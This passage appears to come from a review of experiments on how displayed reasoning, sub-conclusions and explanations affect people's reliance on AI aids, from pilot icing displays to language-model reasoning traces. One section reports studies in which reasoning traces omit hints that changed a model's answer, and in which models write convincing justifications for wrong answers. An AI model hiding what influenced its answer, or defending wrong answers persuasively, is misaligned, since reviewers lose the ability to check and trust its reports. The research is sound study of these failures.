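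The view is also hard to disprove. Before checking, a reviewer can't know exactly how long the check will take or how likely it is to find anything, so the decision to check depends on guesses that experimenters rarely measure. When people fail to check, a defender of the view can always say that checking must have seemed like too much work, or the algorithm too good. Random highlights made people in Lai and Tan's experiment agree with an AI more often, which fits the model only if the highlights raised *p*, as the persuasion view would also claim. A stricter test would first time people on the task and on the explanation, use those times to predict which displays will reduce overreliance, and then run the experiment.

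## What happens when sub-conclusions are shown

Suppose the recruiter's tool displays "reject" and the scores that produced it: 2 out of 5 for experience, 4 for qualifications and 2 for leadership. Each score is itself a judgment, narrower than the one the recruiter has to make about the whole application.

If visible reasoning makes people more critical, the scores should help the recruiter find the error. A recruiter who notices that the applicant ran a warehouse for six years can dispute the 2 for experience without reassessing everything else. If visible reasoning persuades people, two low scores should look like two reasons to reject the applicant, even though one algorithm produced both. If the effect depends on how hard the reasoning is to check, the scores should help only when a single criterion is easier to judge than the whole application.

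### Displays for pilots in icing conditions

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, compared displays of this kind in aircraft cockpits. Ice can make an aircraft's wings or tailplane stall. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it, so the wrong recovery makes the stall worse.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested two aids for pilots in this situation. A status display showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, while a command display showed which response to make. The status display therefore gave pilots a sub-conclusion but not the final conclusion.

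In the study described in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), nine pilots flew with each display and nine flew with neither. Each pilot made 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

Pilots without an aid stalled on 30% of approaches. Pilots with an aid stalled on 18% when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong, averaged over the two displays. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a 70% reliable aid raised the overall stall rate to about 39%, and that an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate of pilots without one.

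Wrong information did more harm on the command display, particularly when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Pilots with a status display still had to work out the response themselves, which probably gave them a chance to notice that the aircraft wasn't behaving as the display indicated. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg's team, which included Sarter, thought a command display might be preferable when a pilot has to act immediately, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action.

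Each group had only nine pilots, so the difference between the displays is somewhat uncertain. Pilots with the status display also saw no recommended action, so the difference doesn't show that adding sub-conclusions to a conclusion helps. The equivalent for the recruiter would be a screen with the three scores and no "reject" recommendation.

### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

Later experiments kept the recommendation and varied how much of the reasoning people saw. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model of what the operator of an intelligent system needs to know: what the system is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the "why".

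Sixty people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Icons on a map marked possible hazards ahead, such as dense fog, and messages from a commander confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and six wrong. Participants had to accept or reject each one while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from the commander.

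Twenty people saw only the suggestion, and another twenty also saw the reason for it. The rest saw both, along with how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one, four or six hours. The table gives the results from the full account, *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of six | Followed when wrong (*b*) |
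|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 19% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 44% |

Showing the reason cut overreliance by almost two-thirds. Participants could compare a stated reason with the commander's messages, which is how visible reasoning is supposed to aid criticism. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions had seen no reasons.

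Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. The age was relevant, since a fresh message from the commander should outweigh a six-hour-old report, but participants had no rule for deciding how old was too old. Wright and colleagues think the extra line made the reasons ambiguous. They had predicted the reversal before running the experiment, so their explanation is not just post hoc.

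The similar rates in the top and bottom rows may have different causes. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of eye movements and responses, concluded that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent and people who saw the most were probably overwhelmed. The second group resembles the people who overlooked the third bathroom when pricing flats.

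In a second convoy experiment, the map also showed hazards on the suggested alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions, perhaps because they could compare the two routes themselves.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

The reasons in the convoy experiment were written for display, but the sub-conclusions in a concept bottleneck model are part of its calculation. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. The model first estimates whether each of several human-readable concepts is present in an input, such as a photograph. It then calculates its conclusion from those estimates alone, so the concepts form a "bottleneck" between the input and the conclusion.

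In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck model that tells two species of sparrow apart. In a simplified version with invented weights, the model checks for three concepts and totals the points for those it finds. A striped chest adds 2 points, a white throat adds 1, and a warm-coloured chest subtracts 1.5. A total above zero means a Savannah sparrow, and a total below zero means a Le Conte's sparrow.

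For one photograph, the model detects the white throat and the warm colour but misses the stripes. The total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model concludes that the bird is a Le Conte's sparrow. A reviewer sees the stripes and switches that concept on, which raises the total to 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 and changes the conclusion to Savannah sparrow. The reviewer needed to know what stripes look like, but nothing about the two species.

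The display is faithful in the same way as MYCIN's list of rules, and the reviewer can also change an item and see how the conclusion changes. Koh and colleagues showed that such models became more accurate when wrong concepts were replaced with the true ones. But a computer made the replacements using an answer key, so the study didn't test whether people would find the wrong concepts or make better decisions after seeing them.

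### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested the design on people. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. It displayed a diagnosis and its estimates for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Every doctor could change these estimates with sliders and see the diagnosis update.

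The doctors edited at least one concept on 32 of the 120 occasions, and on those they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time. On the other 88 they agreed 82% of the time, 12 points above the model's accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted, and that they trusted it too much when they didn't edit.

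The comparison can't establish this because the doctors chose when to edit. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is wrong has the most reason to look for a mistaken concept, so disagreement may have caused the editing. The model may also have been right more often on the images that doctors left alone, in which case they trusted it too much less often than the figures suggest. Doctors who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. No group worked without concepts, so the experiment can't show whether displaying them helped.

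The edits brought the concepts closer to the truth, but they didn't make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. In the sparrow example, correcting the stripes helps because the model gives stripes a sensible weight. If the skin model gave little weight to the features that matter most to dermatologists, correcting those features would do little to improve its diagnoses.

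The team's other experiment used blackjack. The model took pictures of cards as input, displayed concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and then recommended taking a card, standing or surrendering. Anyone who can add up a hand can check most of these concepts in seconds.

The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, chose the best move more often when they saw the concepts. Their accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.0% with a model that was right 99% of the time in tests, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with one that was right 81% of the time. Each group had only 13 people, and the combined difference only just reached statistical significance. Participants also agreed with the model more often when they saw the concepts, which could explain the whole gain in accuracy when the model was almost always right.

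### Suspicious emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments and included the comparison groups that the dermatology study lacked. The 705 participants either classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate or identified the species of sparrows in photographs. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The model displayed six concepts for each item. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. Two of the researchers independently labelled the items and agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the bird concepts.

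The table shows how often participants classified items correctly.

| Task | No help | Conclusion only | Conclusion and concepts | Conclusion and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Neither concept display was significantly better overall than the conclusion alone. Both were better than no help, but the result for unaided people in the sparrow task is less reliable than it looks. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited for that task, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the unaided group.

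The two tasks differ more when right and wrong conclusions are separated. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its conclusion were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw concepts they couldn't edit. *b* therefore fell from 45% to 32%. Judging by the overall figures, *a* stayed at about 87%, so the concepts seem to have helped people tell right conclusions from wrong ones.

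On sparrows, the same kind of display raised *a* from 85% to 90%, and the overall figures imply that *b* also rose, from roughly 45% to 50%. This looks like a general increase in deference, which is the opposite of what the ease-of-checking view predicts, since a striped chest is much easier to verify than an "operational tone". One possible reason is that people already had opinions about suspicious emails and could tell when a concept didn't fit, while most knew nothing about sparrows and had to rely on the model to link features to species.

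Chance is another possible reason. The email result barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047), and the implied rise in *b* for sparrows is so small that it could be partly due to rounding. Bogani and colleagues instead recommend objective concepts and tasks that users find difficult, because editing appeared to help only in the sparrow experiment.

### Two verdicts on a used car

The November 2026 experiment on used cars by Mishra and colleagues is the clearest test of whether agreement among sub-conclusions persuades people. They showed 240 participants photographs, specifications and asking prices from a German car-sales site. Participants judged whether each of 16 prices was reasonable or too high, with the AI's conclusion on the screen from the start. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand.

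The researchers ran a language model, GPT-5.1, three times on each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both to produce the overall conclusion. Half of the participants saw only the overall conclusion. The rest also saw the separate photo and specification verdicts. Within each half, some people also saw a short written explanation with each verdict.

The model reached the overall conclusion in a separate run, so the individual verdicts were not strictly steps towards it. Participants had no obvious way to know this, and the screen looked much as it would if the software had combined two sub-conclusions.

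The two verdicts agreed for half of the cars and disagreed for the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall conclusion was right for exactly 75% of each half. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right. The following table gives the results for the four displays. Some of the rates are calculated from the reported shares of the four outcomes.

| Display | Followed when right (*a*) | Followed when wrong (*b*) | Gap | Accuracy |
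|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Every group was less accurate than someone who accepted all 16 conclusions would have been, and participants made more than two wrong overrides for each corrective one. Accuracy rises down the table mainly because participants who were shown more information accepted more of what the AI proposed.

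Averaged over people with and without explanations, the separate verdicts raised *a* from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut corrective overrides from 41.9% to 35.8% of the AI's errors. Both changes were statistically significant. The separate verdicts increased agreement about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Nearly all of the change came from cars on which the verdicts agreed:

| Cars | Separate verdicts | Followed when right (*a*) | Corrective overrides (1 − *b*) |
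|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agreed | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagreed | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

For every 100 cars on which the verdicts agreed, showing the verdicts led people to keep about seven more right conclusions and miss about three more errors, so accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Showing them would still do more harm than good if a missed error were more than about 2.2 times as serious as a wrong override. At this level of accuracy, the threshold would be three times if deference rose uniformly. It is lower here because *b* rose more than *a*.

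Several predicted effects were not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues expected the separate verdicts to improve overall accuracy, but the gain was 2.2 points (*p* = 0.074), and the experiment could reliably detect only gains of 3.7 points or more. They expected the verdicts to help most when they disagreed, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. They also expected explanations to make the verdicts more useful, but the difference between verdicts with and without explanations could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.30).

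Explanations by themselves improved accuracy (*p* = 0.025 in a test that counted only improvements). They raised *a* from 69.9% to 74.6%, while corrective overrides fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. But the effect on agreement didn't differ significantly between right and wrong conclusions, so the improvement is not good evidence that explanations helped people tell them apart.

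### Why agreement persuaded and disagreement did not warn

Participants may have treated the photo and specification verdicts as two witnesses. If two independent sources are each right 75% of the time and they agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right is

0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%

The same language model produced both verdicts, so one mistaken assumption about a car could affect how it judged both the photographs and the specifications. Anyone who believed the verdicts were independent, however, would have good reason to follow the AI more often when the verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues point to a 2019 experiment by Sami Yousif and colleagues in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation. Participants in the car experiment also received no feedback, so they could not learn that agreement was uninformative there.

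The witness analogy can't fully explain the results, because it also implies that people should become more doubtful when the verdicts conflict. When two independent, equally accurate sources disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. Yet participants followed the AI on cars with conflicting verdicts about as often whether or not they saw the conflict.

Participants may not have known what to make of disagreement between the separate verdicts. Nothing on the screen indicated that it was a warning, and they could still rely on the overall conclusion. The explanations didn't help, because each separate one supported only its own verdict, and the researchers had removed from the overall explanation any language that would have revealed the conflict. The photo verdict also tended to be "reasonable", so a conflict with the specifications may have looked unremarkable. Some participants may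 never have looked at the separate verdicts, as the experiment did not track whether they did.

Participants may also have noticed something odd about these cars on their own. When the verdicts were hidden, they overrode 46.2% of the AI's errors on cars with conflicting verdicts and 37.5% on the others. This comparison depends on only eight cars of each kind that the AI misjudged, so the difference may be due to the particular cars in the experiment.

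Visible disagreement changes decisions in some settings. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhuoran Lu and colleagues in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. People did not get better at telling when the AI was right.

The car display did little to make the algorithm's conclusions easier to check. Judging from the photographs whether a price is reasonable is about as hard as judging it from all the information, and a verdict of "reasonable" gives a buyer no fact about the car to verify. The same is true of a leadership score of 2 out of 5.

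Mishra and colleagues suggest that designers could show the separate verdicts only when they conflict, provided that conflict does predict errors. At first, this would avoid the persuasive effect of visible agreement. But reviewers who used the tool every day would soon learn that the verdicts agreed whenever they weren't shown.

### Seeing a sub-conclusion and changing it

Participants in the car experiment could only look at the separate verdicts, but some of those in the email and sparrow experiments could switch concepts on and off. They changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the right ones, and 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones. People can therefore find errors among sub-conclusions, as the view that visible reasoning aids criticism predicts, though they left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

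In the sparrow task, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. Editing made no difference in the email task. About a third of the people who could edit never did so in either task. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the conclusion (*p* = 0.049).

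That comparison favours editing unfairly, because people who use the switches are probably more careful already. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the whole result, since leaving out people who didn't use the switches didn't raise accuracy on emails. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, but extra care may help more with photographs of unfamiliar birds than with emails. Comparing everyone who could edit with everyone who saw the same concepts without switches avoids the problem. In that comparison, being able to edit raised accuracy by one point on sparrows and not at all on emails.

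Editing may be more useful for showing whether an error affected the algorithm's conclusion. A "reject" can be right even if one of the reasons given for it is false. With editable scores, the recruiter can correct experience from 2 to 4 and see whether the recommendation changes.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data fits this idea. When people couldn't edit the concepts, each additional wrong concept was associated with about 28% lower odds of following a correct conclusion. Wrong concepts had no such effect when people could edit them, and the difference between the groups was just significant (*p* = 0.042). Seeing an error in the reasoning behind a correct conclusion can lead people to wrongly override it, and letting them correct the error and see that the conclusion doesn't change may prevent this.

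This works only if the rest of the calculation is sound. The recruiter can correct the score for experience, but a model that gives experience too little weight will still recommend "reject", and the recruiter may take that as confirmation. The dermatologists had a similar problem when their corrections left most diagnoses unchanged. Giving people more control doesn't necessarily help in other designs either. Furby and colleagues describe an image-labelling study in which people who could direct a model's attention to parts of a picture were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions.

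Editing can also inflate agreement. When blackjack players changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original recommendation 77% of the time and with its final one 83% of the time. With the more accurate model, their changes tended to make its recommendations worse. Some players were probably just exploring, but a recruiter who wants to invite an applicant could raise the scores until the recommendation changes from "reject" to "invite". Unless the employer records the original recommendation as well as the final one, that override would look like agreement with the algorithm.

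## Language-model explanations and reasoning traces

A score gives a recruiter little to argue with, but a language model can give reasons for rejecting an applicant. It might say that the applicant has been out of work for eighteen months, has never run a night shift, and would need a forklift course before starting. The recruiter can dispute each of these reasons but cannot tell from the text whether they actually led to the rejection.

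### Traces, summaries and justifications

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Developers turn such a model into a reasoning model by training it to write at length before it answers, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the training does not reward the earlier text for accurately describing how the model reached that answer.

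That earlier text is the reasoning trace, and it can shape the answer because it comes first. But the model's input still includes the original question, and anything in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the trace.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of reasoning traces, not the traces themselves. A model writes the summary once the trace is complete, and can leave out a wrong turn or a sign of doubt that would have interested a reviewer.

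A language model can justify an answer after the fact without any reasoning trace. If asked to explain why a given answer to a question is right, it will do so even when the answer is wrong. To prepare their experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of twelve factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT produced a usable paragraph every time.

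Palod and colleagues compared all three kinds of text. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers and the traces, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications. Participants rated the justifications the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though they came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers. Participants called the justification helpful 83.0% of the time and the trace 56.5%.

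### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers can test a language model's reasoning trace by introducing a cause for the model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. They can't read the true cause directly from the model, as they could from MYCIN's rules. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers C when an experimenter asks again with a note that a professor favours C. The note very probably caused the change, so a faithful trace would mention it.

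In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and leaked information that the model shouldn't have used. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier test of two models, whose method Young followed, had found 25% and 39%. Across the 12 models, traces acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, 35.5% of the time.

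These percentages depend on who or what judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The differences between models are too large for the choice of method to explain, but a figure such as 39.7% is only approximate.

Many reviewers see only the final answer and the few sentences around it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Among 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, the words appeared in both places 32.4% of the time, only in the trace 55.4%, and in neither 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful traces of the 12 models, but in 92.5% of its cases it mentioned the hint in the trace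 and left it out of the visible answer.

Counting keywords overstates how often traces admit a hint's influence, because a trace can mention a professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. In cases with a professor's hint, about 97% of traces contained one of the relevant words, but a language model that read the full traces judged that only 53.9% acknowledged the influence. The hint may also have had no effect in some of the 10,506 cases, since a model can reach the same wrong answer without it.

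The recruiter's equivalent might be a colleague's comment in the applicant's file that reads "probably a no". The model recommends "reject", and its trace discusses the eighteen-month gap and the missing certificate but not the comment. Both facts are true and are reasonable grounds for hesitation. A recruiter who checks the trace will find every line correct and may become more confident in the recommendation. To find out whether the comment influenced the result, the recruiter would have to delete it and run the tool again. Few tools make this easy, and nothing in the trace would give the recruiter a reason to try it.

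An omitted cause therefore breaks the link between bad conclusions and visibly bad reasons, on which the case for showing reasoning depends.

### Which flaws readers notice

Readers are much worse at noticing a missing step in an argument than a false statement. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw a photograph and a short text describing a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning for that verdict. The researchers left some chains intact and altered the others by removing an essential step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that wasn't in the photograph or the text. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

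| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Essential step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

A missing step raised the share of people who reported errors by only about 24 percentage points, from 15.5% when the reasoning was sound. These participants were asked directly about errors, unlike a recruiter working through two hundred applications. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models.

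Park's omissions left a gap in the argument that readers could notice. When a model omits the real cause of its answer, its argument can still be complete, as the recruiter's was, so readers would probably do worse than 39%.

People can be very good at finding a false step in a short calculation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, GPT-5's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. Each person saw the same problem in six formats, some with one planted error. People identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, 90.5% when the text divided the problem into smaller questions, 57.1% when it set out a plan and then carried it out, and 52.2% when it applied a general template to the problem.

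Participants' preferences didn't follow their performance. The plan was the most popular format, with 26% of votes, ahead of plain steps with 22%. Lim and colleagues also emphasise false alarms, which were lowest for plain steps (7.7%) and highest for smaller questions (20.8%). However, each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so these rates probably represent two and five false alarms. The gap in locating errors, between 95.5% and 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from only about twenty readings of each format.

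A reviewer who finds a faulty step must still decide whether to accept the conclusion. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions with a language model's answers and step-by-step rationales. Half of the rationales were flawed. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones.

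Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that people use rationales to decide how far to trust an answer, and participants' comments support this. But the answers appear to have been right in both versions, as the one about Miami was. If so, the eight-point drop was an increase in underreliance. People who noticed the absurd sentence about California had a fair reason to distrust the model, but that didn't justify rejecting its conclusion. The experiment had no group without a rationale, so it can't show whether displaying one made people more accepting of the answers.

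### Answers that people could check, and answers they couldn't

Kim and colleagues did include that comparison. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictitious AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to websites, or with both an explanation and links. The table shows the agreement rates Kim and colleagues report, and the accuracy column is calculated from those rates.

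| Display | Followed when right (*a*) | Followed when wrong (*b*) | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

People who saw only Theta's answer followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the team kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to be the ones that people already believed.

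Kim and colleagues emphasise that explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, but the team found no reliable difference between the two increases. If the difference is real, the explanations did a little to overcome people's misconceptions as well as persuading them. The explanations also made people more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

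Links lowered *b* by ten points and raised *a* by six, although people opened a link on only about 28% of the questions that had links and no explanation. If the links had no effect on people who ignored them, opening one must have reduced agreement with a wrong answer by about 36 points. Adding an explanation above the same links undid most of the drop in *b*. People then followed 76.9% of wrong answers, nearly as many as with no help.

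Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, but gave Brazil's share as more than two-thirds. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. A contradiction is the only kind of flaw a reader can catch without looking anything up. But the contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions they appeared in may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

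Palod and colleagues wanted a task in which people could check almost nothing, so they chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished secondary school but had no specialist training. Participants judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right (four were) and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Twenty-five participants saw each display.

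| Display | Accepted when right (*a*) | Accepted when wrong (*b*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as large with traces as with arguments on both sides, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both cases. Only the one-sided justification raised acceptance of both right and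 wrong answers.

The results don't support a firm conclusion in either direction, because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, and differences of ten points in *b* could easily be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests. Still, the result for traces is surprising if the persuasion view is right, because readers who couldn't solve the problems seem to have got something useful out of pages of raw working.

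When people rated a trace helpful, they accepted its answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they rated the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Readers can notice that a trace rambles or keeps changing direction without understanding the chemistry, and this may be a sign that the model was struggling. A justification offers no such sign because the model writing it only has to defend a finished answer. But people gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

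### Longer text and stronger prose

Long traces also take effort to read, which may leave people less able to judge. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those on the American law-school admission test with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right half the time.

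| Display | Problems solved, out of ten | Own estimate | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The comparison between answers and summaries is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries increased people's trust in the chatbot but not the number of problems they solved. People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems.

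The group with full traces did clearly worse, but it used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's traces are hidden. Fernandes and colleagues selected problems on which the two models scored the same, but participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have handled less well. The button was another difference between the groups.

Someone who copied the chatbot throughout would have solved five problems, so the fall from 6.18 to 5.46 is consistent with more copying. Participants' own accounts also suggest more copying. About 35% of those with full traces described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those with summaries. Roughly 10% complained that the traces were a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often people followed right and wrong answers, so we can't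 tell whether deference or confusion caused the drop.

More forceful prose has had less effect than its critics feared. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Others also saw a narrative explanation, which the researchers had requested in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

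Only the neutral explanation led people to follow the AI more than the prediction alone did, by a statistically significant margin. The persuasive version came close to significance, and the extreme version did not. The team had expected people to follow the AI more as the style became more persuasive. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme version, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. Perhaps the overblown language made them suspicious.

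Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. Marusich and colleagues suggest that this is because the explanations led people to follow wrong predictions more often, which made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In their exploratory analysis, people's rate of following wrong predictions did rise at least as much as their rate of following right ones. But accuracy would also have barely changed if both rates had risen equally. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following it five percentage points more often in both cases would add only two points of accuracy.

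Stated confidence may sway reviewers more than persuasive style does. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, ending the rationale with a sentence saying the model was sure of its reasoning raised acceptance from 91% to 96%, and a sentence saying it was unsure lowered acceptance to 84%. Park and colleagues found that words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by nearly 40%, compared with a neutral tone, without changing how much they agreed or trusted. Both teams assigned the confidence at random, so it carried no information about whether the reasoning was sound.

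### Knowing something the model doesn't

A reviewer who knows a fact that the model lacks should be best able to resist the model's written reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each applicant had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers set the right decision with a formula that gave personality fit the most weight, but withheld that rating from the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

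Participants first studied ten past decisions to learn how the ratings related to hiring. For each applicant, they made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final choice, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a brief version with one line of argument, and the third saw an extensive version with three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation. For the first 20 applicants, some information was missing for both the participants and the AI. For the next 20, participants had that information, and the researchers told them that the AI did not.

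| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information as the AI | Agreement, with personality fit | Rise in accuracy from knowing personality fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

With or without the reasoning, participants agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked, and they became more accurate. But agreement fell less among those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning could discuss only education and experience, which participants could already see, and it gave them no reason to discount what they knew about personality. The extra four points of agreement are slightly less than one applicant in twenty. Because participants were randomly assigned to see the reasoning or not, and all made a first choice without it, the increase is good evidence that the text itself changed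 people's minds.

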